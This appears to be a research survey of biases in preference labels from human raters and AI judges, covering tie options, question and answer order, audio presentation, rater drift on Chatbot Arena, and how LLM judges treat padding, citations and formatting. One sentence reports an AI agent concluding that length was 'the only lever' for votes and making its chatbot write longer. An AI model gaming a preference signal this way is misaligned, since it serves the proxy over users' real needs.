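Wang and colleagues gave HelpSteer2's raters no tie button because they wanted raters to choose between the answers and look closely at small differences. Raters could still mark both answers as invalid. The students had the option of choosing neither answer and used it 20% of the time.

A forced choice may reveal a real difference that a coarse score hides. When two HelpSteer2 answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices distinguish answers more finely than scores do. But a shared bias would produce the same result if most raters chose between close answers by picking the fuller one. NVIDIA also filtered the labels, which makes consistent preferences more common.

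How much a tie button changes the measured bias depends on how raters choose when they see no difference between two answers. For example, raters might see no difference in 20% of pairs and pick the longer answer in 60% of the others. If the interface forces a choice and they pick the longer answer in 75% of the pairs where they see no difference, its overall share rises to 63%. If they choose at random in those pairs, it falls to 58%. Someone comparing a dataset collected with a tie button to one collected without could mistake either change for a difference between the raters.

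### The order of questions

The strongest evidence on screen layout comes from a different task, judging whether tweets contain hate speech or offensive language. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 917 Americans to one of five layouts, all with the same definitions. In each layout, three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
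|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People found the fewest examples of both categories on the single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. When people worked through all the tweets twice, they found more of whichever category they looked for first, possibly because they got tired. Kern and colleagues also cite an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

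These results show that layout can move labels by several percentage points when the items are held fixed and the raters are assigned at random. They don't carry over directly to preference labels, because a general reluctance to say yes, like a rater's severity, largely cancels out when a rater compares two answers. An earlier question could still draw attention to one feature. NVIDIA's raters, for example, score each answer's verbosity before they choose between the two. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 guidelines define verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can receive different scores. After scoring verbosity, a rater might give length more weight in the preference, or less, feeling that they had already dealt with it. Asking half of the raters for their preference first would show which of these effects occurs.

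Earlier items can also influence how annotators rate later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed a tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones in a row. The paper cites similar effects in other tasks, including the annotation of hate speech and offensive language (Beck and colleagues, 2024). A rater who has just read ten long answers might likewise find the next one short. Each Estonian annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which spreads such effects across the dataset but adds to the disagreement between annotators.

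### Which answer comes first

Raters may also favour an answer because of its position. In HelpSteer2, they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. As with HelpSteer3, stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Alternatively, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the later answer may make a stronger impression. The second answers also received higher helpfulness scores more often, but raters could see both answers when scoring them, so position may have affected the scores too.

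Dsouza and Kovatchev could separate position bias from a difference in quality because their students also scored each answer on its own. The students chose the first answer in 43% of pairs and the second in 37%. In the separate scoring, they gave the top score to 23% of the first answers and 16% of the second. The first answers therefore seem to have been better, and the researchers found no sign of position bias.

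Randomising the positions removes the problem of unequal quality. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) placed answers on the left or right at random and found no preference for either side. Its nearly 3,000 labels were enough to detect a lean of about three percentage points. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people also chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the order was random.

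Position seems to matter more when answers appear one at a time than when they appear side by side. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, presented answers in sequence and found that people rated the second higher. The effect was about as strong for people who read the answers as for those who heard them, so it doesn't depend on audio. However, the side-by-side results come from other studies, which used different people and prompts.

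To see what randomisation does to the other biases, we can add a position effect, π, to the model of choices:

P(first answer wins) = σ(β_first − β_second + Σ γ_f Δf + π)

If π is positive, raters lean towards the first answer. When the order is random, the longer answer comes first about half the time, so π raises its chance of winning as often as it lowers it. For example, a pool with no position bias might pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the pool also had an equally strong preference for the first position, the longer answer would win 69% of the time when it came first and 50% when it came second, or just under 60% on average. The length bias would be almost unchanged, although many individual labels would depend on the order.

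A very strong position effect also shrinks the measured length bias. If raters picked the first of two otherwise equal answers 75% of the time, the longer answer's average share would fall to about 58%. Broukhim and colleagues point out that randomising the order of answers corrects the totals but makes individual raters disagree more.

Randomising position can't remove an effect that changes γ_f, the weight that raters give to a feature. If an interface makes lists look attractive, they look attractive in both positions. Every rater on that interface shares the effect, so to detect it you need to assign raters at random to that interface or a second one.

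### How raters read

The way people read could cause one shared effect. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and 300 people revealed the words by moving a mouse over them. The mouse movements approximately recorded what each person read.

People often stopped reading before the end of an answer. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the answers they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose, and most of the skipped words were near the end. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. It's also possible that some people rejected an answer because they missed something useful at the end. Either way, the opening has more influence than the ending, which could contribute to the prefix bias that Lambert mentions.

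This habit could favour long answers, because a rater can see an answer's length at a glance but has to read to the end to find an error in the last paragraph. It could also hurt long answers if the extra material is useful and raters don't reach it. The study didn't estimate a length coefficient, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

People reread part of the material in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and the rejected one in 25.4%, which suggests that they were often confirming a choice they had nearly made. Rereading was more common among people who agreed with each other, while moving back and forth between the answers was more common among those who disagreed.

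People who disagreed had read about the same share of the words as people who agreed (57% and 58%), so skimming did not make labels noticeably less consistent. However, three people who all skip the last paragraph can agree and miss the same mistake. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers. They caution that reading with a mouse is less natural than ordinary reading, and some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

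### When raters listen

Audio changes the interface more, because it removes headings, bold type and the visible size of an answer. Broukhim and colleagues tested its effect with 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers. They randomly assigned Americans to read the answers or hear a speech program read them aloud, and analysed the labels of 94 people. About nine people in each group rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then picked a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each answer to the end before they could replay it or skip around.

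Readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher. The length coefficient was 4.92 points for readers and 3.52 for listeners (p = 0.045 for the difference). Broukhim and colleagues suggest that length is less useful as a shortcut for listeners, who can't skim an answer or see how long it is.

Another possibility is that listeners simply used less of the scale. On average, listeners rated the answer they picked as the winner 27.9 points higher than the other answer, while readers rated theirs 41.7 points higher. Listeners' gaps were about two-thirds the size of readers', and their length coefficient was about 70% as large. Listeners may therefore have cared about length nearly as much as readers did, relative to how far apart they placed the answers. The coefficients come from the sliders, so a direct test would be to compare how often each group picked the longer answer as the winner.

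If developers who turn ratings into preference labels treated every gap under 20 points as a tie, they would discard about half of the listeners' declared preferences but a smaller share of the readers'.

Readers' and listeners' average ratings favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts. That is close to chance, but many pairs were nearly equal, and without a second group of readers we can't tell how often two groups would agree in the same medium. The two groups favoured different answers for 68% of prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of self-contained ones. Listeners had read the earlier conversation as text and then heard the answers, which may have made it harder to connect the two.

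In follow-up tests on 30 prompts, the size of the length effect depended on the voice. The most expressive voice had a coefficient of 6.68, higher than the 5.32 for text on the same prompts, while another voice had 1.83. Each voice had only 15 to 17 raters, so these figures are rough, but audio does not appear to have a single length bias. When people also heard the earlier conversation, the coefficients fell to 0.64 with one voice and 1.29 with two, neither clearly different from zero. In the one-voice version, nearly half of the raters rated everything almost the same, which would hide a length bias or any other effect.

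Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked people about length directly. Raters read or heard GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts and scored them from 0 to 2 on several qualities. The average score for suitable length was 1.70 for text and 1.44 for audio, and about 90% of the lower scores were for answers that were too long. The average helpfulness score was 1.95 for both. People who found a spoken answer too long therefore still considered it helpful. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have missed the problem.

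Neither study found that listeners prefer short answers overall. Cho and colleagues then trained models on 20,000 comparisons from people who had only heard the answers. Broukhim and colleagues note that the best of these models still wrote longer answers than the model it started from, and that people preferred those longer answers.

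## Change over time in the same raters and in later ones

A pool's labels can change from month to month because its raters change how they judge, because new people join, or because the chatbots they judge improve. Researchers can check whether the raters themselves have changed by having them rate the same answers again.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured test–retest agreement for preference labels in a study of personalised chatbots. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. A model had written one answer with access to notes about the participant's life and the other without them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

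Participants preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so in some of the other 32% of cases they may have moved to a tie instead of choosing the opposite answer.

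People with fairly clear preferences can still have a rate of 68%, contradicting themselves on about a third of the material. Suppose a rater has a favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time on each occasion. The two choices will match in 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²).

Test–retest agreement also doesn't show whether a bias has changed. Suppose a rater picks the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, then changes 32 of those 100 choices the second time. If 16 changes go in each direction, the longer answer wins 60 times again and the bias hasn't changed. If 24 of the 32 go from the longer answer to the shorter one, the longer answer wins only 44 times and the bias has reversed. Agreement is 68% in both cases. The study didn't report how often the returning participants chose the longer answer each time, so it measures the noise in their labels but not the stability of their biases.

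The result helps to interpret the experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev in which students' preferences matched across two question formats in only 60% of cases. If people repeat their own choices about 68% of the time when the format stays the same, much of the students' inconsistency may have been unrelated to the format. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and questions.

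### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, the researchers matched prompts using software that measures similarity of meaning. They found 683 pairs and counted 136 of them (19.9%) as inconsistent because the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

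The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. If that median covers all the raters, the more consistent raters must have supplied a disproportionate share of the 683 pairs.

Only some of the 136 pairs show a person changing their mind about the same answer. In 70 of them, the prompts were identical but the answers differed, and a person who gives a good answer 80 points and a poor one 50 is being consistent. In 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and chatbot were all the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Because the researchers selected the pairs for their inconsistency, these 44 show that large changes happen but not how often.

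The researchers then sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, the survey research term for answers from people who have no real opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 other cases, the rater seemed to have weighed legitimate considerations differently each time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

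The researchers inferred these explanations partly from the subject of the conversation. Scores can also change because a person uses the scale differently, which would not affect a choice between two answers. Someone who gives every adequate greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next would still choose a polite greeting over a rude one on both days. The PRISM scores may therefore make people look less consistent than preference labels would.

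The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, with no exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues selected seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of the pairs differed only in wording. Across these three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average harm rating for each wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
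|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individual ratings were about equally inconsistent for the app and the reactor, but the average changed much more for the reactor. For the app, ratings moved in both directions and the changes nearly cancelled out, so a developer could deal with the inconsistency by averaging over more raters. For the reactor, one wording raised the average by 14.9 points, and adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of that shift. The raters may have had a reason for the shift, since one prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing an automatic shutdown, and people could reasonably disagree about whether these are equally dangerous.

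In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. Raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases. In a follow-up survey, 2 of 15 people changed their rating by at least 15 points when only the wording changed.

### Why inconsistent raters seemed more lenient

The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also rated prompts as less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore made the verdicts harsher, which helps explain why so many verdicts flipped, as described at the start of the report.

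The 13.2 points are the gap between two halves of the pool, though the paper's summary presents them as the effect of removing the less consistent half. If each half gave the same number of ratings, removing that half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Part of the relationship between harshness and consistency may come from the scale. A person who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily give two similar prompts very different scores. This would make harsh raters look more consistent even if they paid no more attention than the others.

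Developers couldn't easily have screened out the inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. A developer would have to repeat some items in the task to find such raters.

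A rater's attitude to harm, like other kinds of severity, mostly cancels out of preference labels, except when one answer complies with a risky request and the other refuses. A lenient rater sees less need to refuse and will choose the compliant answer more often. If the compliant answers are also longer, removing inconsistent raters could change the measured length bias even if people like long answers as much as before.

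### Agreement during a labelling campaign

Raters can also come to agree less during a long project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, asked three students to label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After training, the students worked through seven batches over about ten weeks. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end.

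Harder tweets don't seem to explain the decline, since agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software could identify its language. The students worked faster as the project went on, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign of fatigue.

The time between the students' labels was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. One explanation is that each student's standard varied from day to day. However, the short gaps came mainly from the early batches, when the students may have been more careful, and students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been working side by side.

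The study measured agreement on sentiment labels rather than bias. If raters became similarly careless in a preference task, the length coefficient would shrink from batch to batch, even if they liked long answers as much as before. Tired raters who kept pressing the same button would also add position bias, but randomizing the order of the answers would largely offset it.

### Stress and workload that raters share

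Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines contributed to the decline. The sharpest fall came in the fifth batch, which coincided with end-of-quarter tests and assignments. The seventh batch took a month to complete as the semester was ending. A deadline affects all the students in a pool at about the same time, so its effects may not cancel out across students.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that something similar could happen to paid raters. They define rater state as a person's current emotions, attention and self-control, as opposed to lasting traits such as age or beliefs. Raters might carry over stress from content moderation work for the same company, or be distressed by prompts about violence, abuse or self-harm while comparing chatbots' answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under prolonged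 strain would increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The effect should be strongest for prompts about distress, loneliness or loss, and close to zero for neutral questions.

They describe the effect on the average label with a simple equation:

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the chance that raters would normally prefer a particular answer, f is the share of labels they give under strain, and δ is the change in that chance when they are strained. If strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a reassuring answer, the overall rate at which they choose it rises by three points, for example from 50% to 53%. This is a shift of about 0.12 in log-odds, slightly more than the margin of 0.1 suggested earlier for calling a bias stable.

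Like any systematic error, this shift doesn't average out, provided that the strain continues and pushes people in the same direction. It doesn't require raters to influence each other. But shared conditions also make raters' errors more alike, so each extra rater adds less information. For groups of equal size, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two raters in the same group. With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, and the pool provides only as much information as about 48 independent raters. A developer who treated the raters as independent would therefore be far too confident about small differences between months.

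The hypothesis is untested. These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference labels. Most of the documented stress comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how many moderators also compare chatbots' answers or how much distressing material they see when they do.

A change in labels over time would not by itself confirm the hypothesis, because new guidelines, prompts or chatbots could produce the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their case would be weaker if labels stayed stable after accounting for these changes. The most direct test needs companies' records of what each rater had seen and for how long. A company could also randomly assign raters to shifts with or without distressing material, and have both groups label the same pairs before and after it would appear.

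### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena provides evidence from many more people. Its visitors can vote for either answer, declare a tie, or choose "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only comparisons between fixed versions of models, either dated releases that the developers described as unchanging or models with published weights. Visitors learned the models' names only after voting.

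Chen and colleagues compared votes on each pair of models at different times. The table shows the average change per month in percentage points.

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, as a share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Visitors chose "both are bad" 17.1% of the time on average, so an increase of 1.71 points a month is large. The increase also appears without a regression. Among the fourteen pairs of models with at least 50 votes in each of the periods May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

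When visitors did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January. The 95% interval for the total change over those months runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. These choices were less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points, but that period had few votes and a small set of models. Because 92% of the study's votes date from 2024, the evidence for a stable ranking applies mainly to that year.

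### A threshold that moves

Chen and colleagues explain how visitors can become harsher without changing their order of preference. In their model, the visitor perceives answers A and B as having qualities q_A and q_B, and considers an answer acceptable only if it reaches a threshold, r. The visitor chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

A rater rejects both answers only when the better one falls below the rater's threshold. If A has a quality of 6 and B a quality of 4, a rater with a threshold of 5 votes for A and a rater with a threshold of 7 rejects both answers, even though the two raters agree that A is better.

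The model alone doesn't guarantee that the stronger chatbot will keep the same share of decisive votes. As the threshold rises, comparisons between two mediocre answers drop out, and the stronger chatbot might have won a larger or smaller share of these than of the rest. Chen and colleagues expected a stable share because people can compare two answers on the screen directly, but have to judge whether an answer is good enough against a standard in memory.

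More "both are bad" votes could also mean that visitors read the answers more closely and noticed more faults, which would lower the perceived qualities instead of raising the threshold. The votes are consistent with both explanations, which have different implications for rater bias. A higher threshold would leave a preference for length or confidence unchanged, while closer reading could weaken it by revealing padding and errors. Closer reading should probably also help visitors identify the stronger model, but the flat share in 2024 shows no sign of that.

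Over the same period, the models on the site improved enough that one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet visitors chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Their standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

Visitors were no harsher in their next vote after seeing a strong model, so their most recent comparison doesn't explain the change. This fits a standard that forms gradually over many experiences. Chen and colleagues also point to drift in the opposite direction in an online labour market, where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work.

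### Other explanations for harsher votes

People may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. The voting records don't include the text of the questions, but they include the language, whether the question involved code or mathematics, and seven indicators of difficulty that an AI model assigned. After adjustment for these, the increase was 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 for easy questions in English that needed only one turn. It was 1.61 for questions that many visitors had asked, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

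The developers might also have changed how they ran supposedly fixed models. A new system prompt, for example, would often make the answers longer or shorter. For pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length, the increase was smaller but still clear, at 1.16 points a month.

Arena changed its voting page 56 times during the study. Chen and colleagues measured the trend within the periods between changes to exclude any jump caused by a new layout. The increase was 2.61 points a month when they divided the study at the eleven largest changes and 1.03 when they divided it at all 56. The drift was upward in both cases, but its size depends on how the researchers allow for changes to the interface.

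These checks make it likely that most of the change came from the visitors. They rule out changes in the questions less well than changes in the models, because a question can become harder in ways that the seven indicators miss. Having new visitors relabel old pairs would remove this uncertainty.

### The same voters or different ones

Votes could become harsher without anyone changing their standards if the first visitors were enthusiasts and later ones were sceptics. Chen and colleagues tested this by using an identifier in Arena's records to follow voters over time.

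| Comparison | Monthly increase in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same identifier, observed over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same identifier and same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes of later and earlier arrivals | 1.25 |

Individual voters seem to have become harsher, and newcomers were already harsher when they arrived. The newcomers had no earlier votes on record, so they may have formed their standards by using better chatbots elsewhere. Voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to choose "both are bad" than less experienced voters in the same month.

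However, the identifier comes from a network address. Everyone in a household, office or university may share one address, and someone who votes at home and on a phone may have two. A provider can also reassign an address to a different customer. What looks like one voter becoming harsher could therefore be a later, harsher person using the same address. If this explained the whole result, the increase within identifiers should be close to the 1.25 points a month for newcomers. It was higher, at 1.90, or 1.50 after adjustment for the number of earlier votes. That points to real change within people, but the comparison is indirect.

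The identifiers that researchers could follow are also unusual. Only 6% of identifiers appeared over a month or more, although they produced 29% of the votes on fixed models. The estimate for the same identifier and the same pair of models comes from just 1,292 identifiers. People who return to compare chatbots for months may adjust their standards faster than casual users or paid raters.

### Correcting for the drift with reference models

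Because the change affected nearly all models alike, researchers can measure it on some models and subtract it from others. Suppose visitors reject both answers in 15% of one model's comparisons in January and 25% in June. If the share rose by nine points over the same months in comparisons between other models that had not changed, subtracting those nine points leaves an increase of one point for the first model.

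Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frequently judged models, estimating the monthly changes for each one only from pairs that didn't include it. Before the correction, "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the increase was statistically significant for seventeen models. After the correction, the average increase was 0.19 points, and it was significant for three models. Tracking each model separately would have led to the wrong conclusion that seventeen of them were getting worse.

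The correction assumes that a change in standards affects all models about equally. If visitors became less tolerant of padding in particular, wordy models would lose more than concise ones, and subtracting the average change would leave a difference between them. An uneven effect like this might explain why three models still had a significant increase after the correction, but they could also have received different kinds of questions.

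Developers may not want to remove every change. If people now need better answers than they did in 2023, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw and the corrected figures. They also suggest asking raters which answer is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable.

These results favour direct comparisons over scores when a developer wants to combine preference labels from different years. A label that records only which answer the rater preferred depends less on the rater's current standard than a helpfulness score or a "both are bad" vote does. Having an AI labeller relabel old pairs after an update would also show whether its labelling had changed.

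### Whether preferences for style drifted

Visitors' preferences for style could change even if the ranking of models stayed stable. Suppose the stronger model in a pair usually writes longer and more accurate answers. If visitors came to care less about length and more about accuracy, that model could win just as often as before. Chen and colleagues used the votes to classify models as stronger or weaker, so the models' ratings already include any advantage from style.

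Rising standards can also make a style preference look weaker than it is, because analysts often count "both are bad" as half a win for each answer. At the 2024 rate, decisive votes on an unchanged pair of models would have fallen from about 71% of all votes in January to 56% in August. If visitors picked the longer answer in 60% of decisive votes throughout that period, and chose "tie" or "both are bad" regardless of length, the longer answer's average score would have fallen from 57.1% to 55.6%. In log-odds, this is a reduction of about a fifth without any change in taste. All the style coefficients would shrink by a similar proportion, so analysts could detect the problem by checking whether the ratios between them had stayed about the same.

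Two sets of coefficients from different years allow a more direct comparison. The earlier set comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the analysis by Li and colleagues described above. The later set comes from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten AI agents trained chatbots from the same base model. Visitors to a website and to a conference on language models compared the chatbots without knowing which was which. The agents then used the votes to train new versions, and people voted again. Huang and colleagues followed Arena's method but estimated the coefficients from their own votes, 795 in round one and 1,096 in round two. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

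| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round one, 2026 | RSI Arena, round two, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The preference for length looks similar in 2024 and 2026. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, one that was longer by a standard deviation would have won about 56% of the time in 2024, and 54% and 60% in the two later rounds. The average coefficient for the two later rounds, with more weight on the more precise one, is about 0.31, with an interval from roughly 0.18 to 0.43. This interval includes the 2024 figure but also a substantial decrease or increase, so it is weak evidence that the size of the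 bias stayed the same.

The coefficient for lists was much larger in 2026, averaging about 0.25 over the two rounds (interval roughly 0.13 to 0.37), compared with 0.031 in 2024. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A general reduction in noise is also unlikely to explain it, because that would have increased the length coefficient about eightfold too.

But people's liking for lists may not have grown. Visitors to an AI conference could have different tastes from Arena's visitors, and many questions in the later study came from a prepared collection. The answers also differed, and Huang and colleagues standardised each feature within their own comparisons, so a typical difference in list items may have been larger than in Arena's data.

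The two 2026 rounds also differ from each other, though they were only days apart. The length coefficient more than doubled, and the preference for bold type disappeared. Neither change is statistically significant when we compare the rounds directly; the interval for the change in the length coefficient is about −0.03 to 0.48. The two rounds differ more from each other on length than either does from the 2024 figure, so we can't tell from these data whether there is a gradual trend or just ordinary variation between small samples.

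The chatbots also changed between the rounds, and five of the ten wrote longer answers in the second. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and encouraged its chatbot to write more. The median answer from another agent's chatbot grew from 61 to 508 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. These changes may have altered the range of lengths, and with it the unit of the standardised coefficient.

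New styles can complicate comparisons over longer periods. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and they added emoji and sentiment to the features that Arena measures. If cheerful answers also contain more lists, an apparent change in raters' preference for lists could partly reflect a change in how chatbots write.

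Few other studies provide estimates for separate periods. Zilinskas and colleagues resampled French votes by week but did not test for a trend. Arena's public records could provide a better test. They contain the length of both answers for about 1.8 million votes, most of them between models that didn't change. Researchers could estimate the length coefficient for each month within the same pairs of models, and express it per 100 tokens to keep the unit fixed.

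## AI labellers: changing the model or its prompt

An AI labeller, often called a judge, is a language model that gives preference labels in place of a person. Researchers send it instructions, a user's question and two answers, and read the verdict from its reply. The model replaces the rater pool, the prompt replaces the guidelines, and a new version of the model resembles the same pool at a later date.

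Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used a typical prompt in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They told the model to weigh six qualities, including accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' length and order and the assistants' names. The model gave a brief explanation, then the letter of the answer it chose.

In one item, the user asks "How far are you from Paris?" One answer explains that an AI has no physical location, and the other admits it isn't sure of the distance. The researchers added a claim that 90% of people preferred the second answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still chose the first, because the second implies that the assistant has a physical location.

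Some newer AI labellers, called typed decision models, return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, gave the first answer a probability of 93%.

### Seven models on the same pairs

Lukassen and colleagues tested seven language models on pairs with a better and a worse answer. The table shows how changing one thing about the better answer affected how often each model chose it, in percentage points. The last five models in the table date from 2026.

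| Model | Moved to second place | Padded | Given an invented citation | Rewritten in an emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −42 | +9 | +6 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | −22 | −4 | −14 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | −19 | −32 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | −12 | −36 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −39 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −6 | −10 | −38 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −2 | −18 | −36 | −68 |

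All five 2026 models penalise padding, citations and emotion, and the order of the effects is the same in each, but their sizes vary. The penalty for padding the better answer is almost twice as large with GPT-6.1 Sol as with Qwen, a bigger difference than chance would explain.

The two older models behave differently. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues listed three biases of AI labellers, including position and length biases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo shows both of these. It strongly favours the first answer and rewards padding. The 2026 models have almost no position bias, and they penalise padding.

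The padding was redundant by design, with phrases such as "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1", so that reversal doesn't mean that newer models prefer short answers. GPT-4 already distinguished repetition from useful detail in 2024. When Hu and colleagues had it compare answers with versions that contained the same text three times, the repetitive versions lost more often than they won.

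The results for the emotional rewrites are also hard to interpret. One angry version begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which many people would mark down too. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that such rewrites may make an answer less clear.

A model can acquire a bias when its developers adapt it for labelling. Telling Qwen that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 in 100 of its verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the researchers only repeated a prompt. The same claim changed 26 and 27 in 100 for two decision models built on Qwen. All eight decision models in the study had a position bias, but its direction varied. Tev1 favoured the second answer and Solar Decide the first.

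### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured preferences for length and formatting separately in five slightly older models. In the length test, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In the formatting test, both answers had the same content, but one used Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. The models could declare a tie. Each score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

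| Model | Longer | Formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five models favoured formatting, but the strength of the preference varied more than sevenfold. Their length preferences differed even in direction. With only 50 length pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, every model chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

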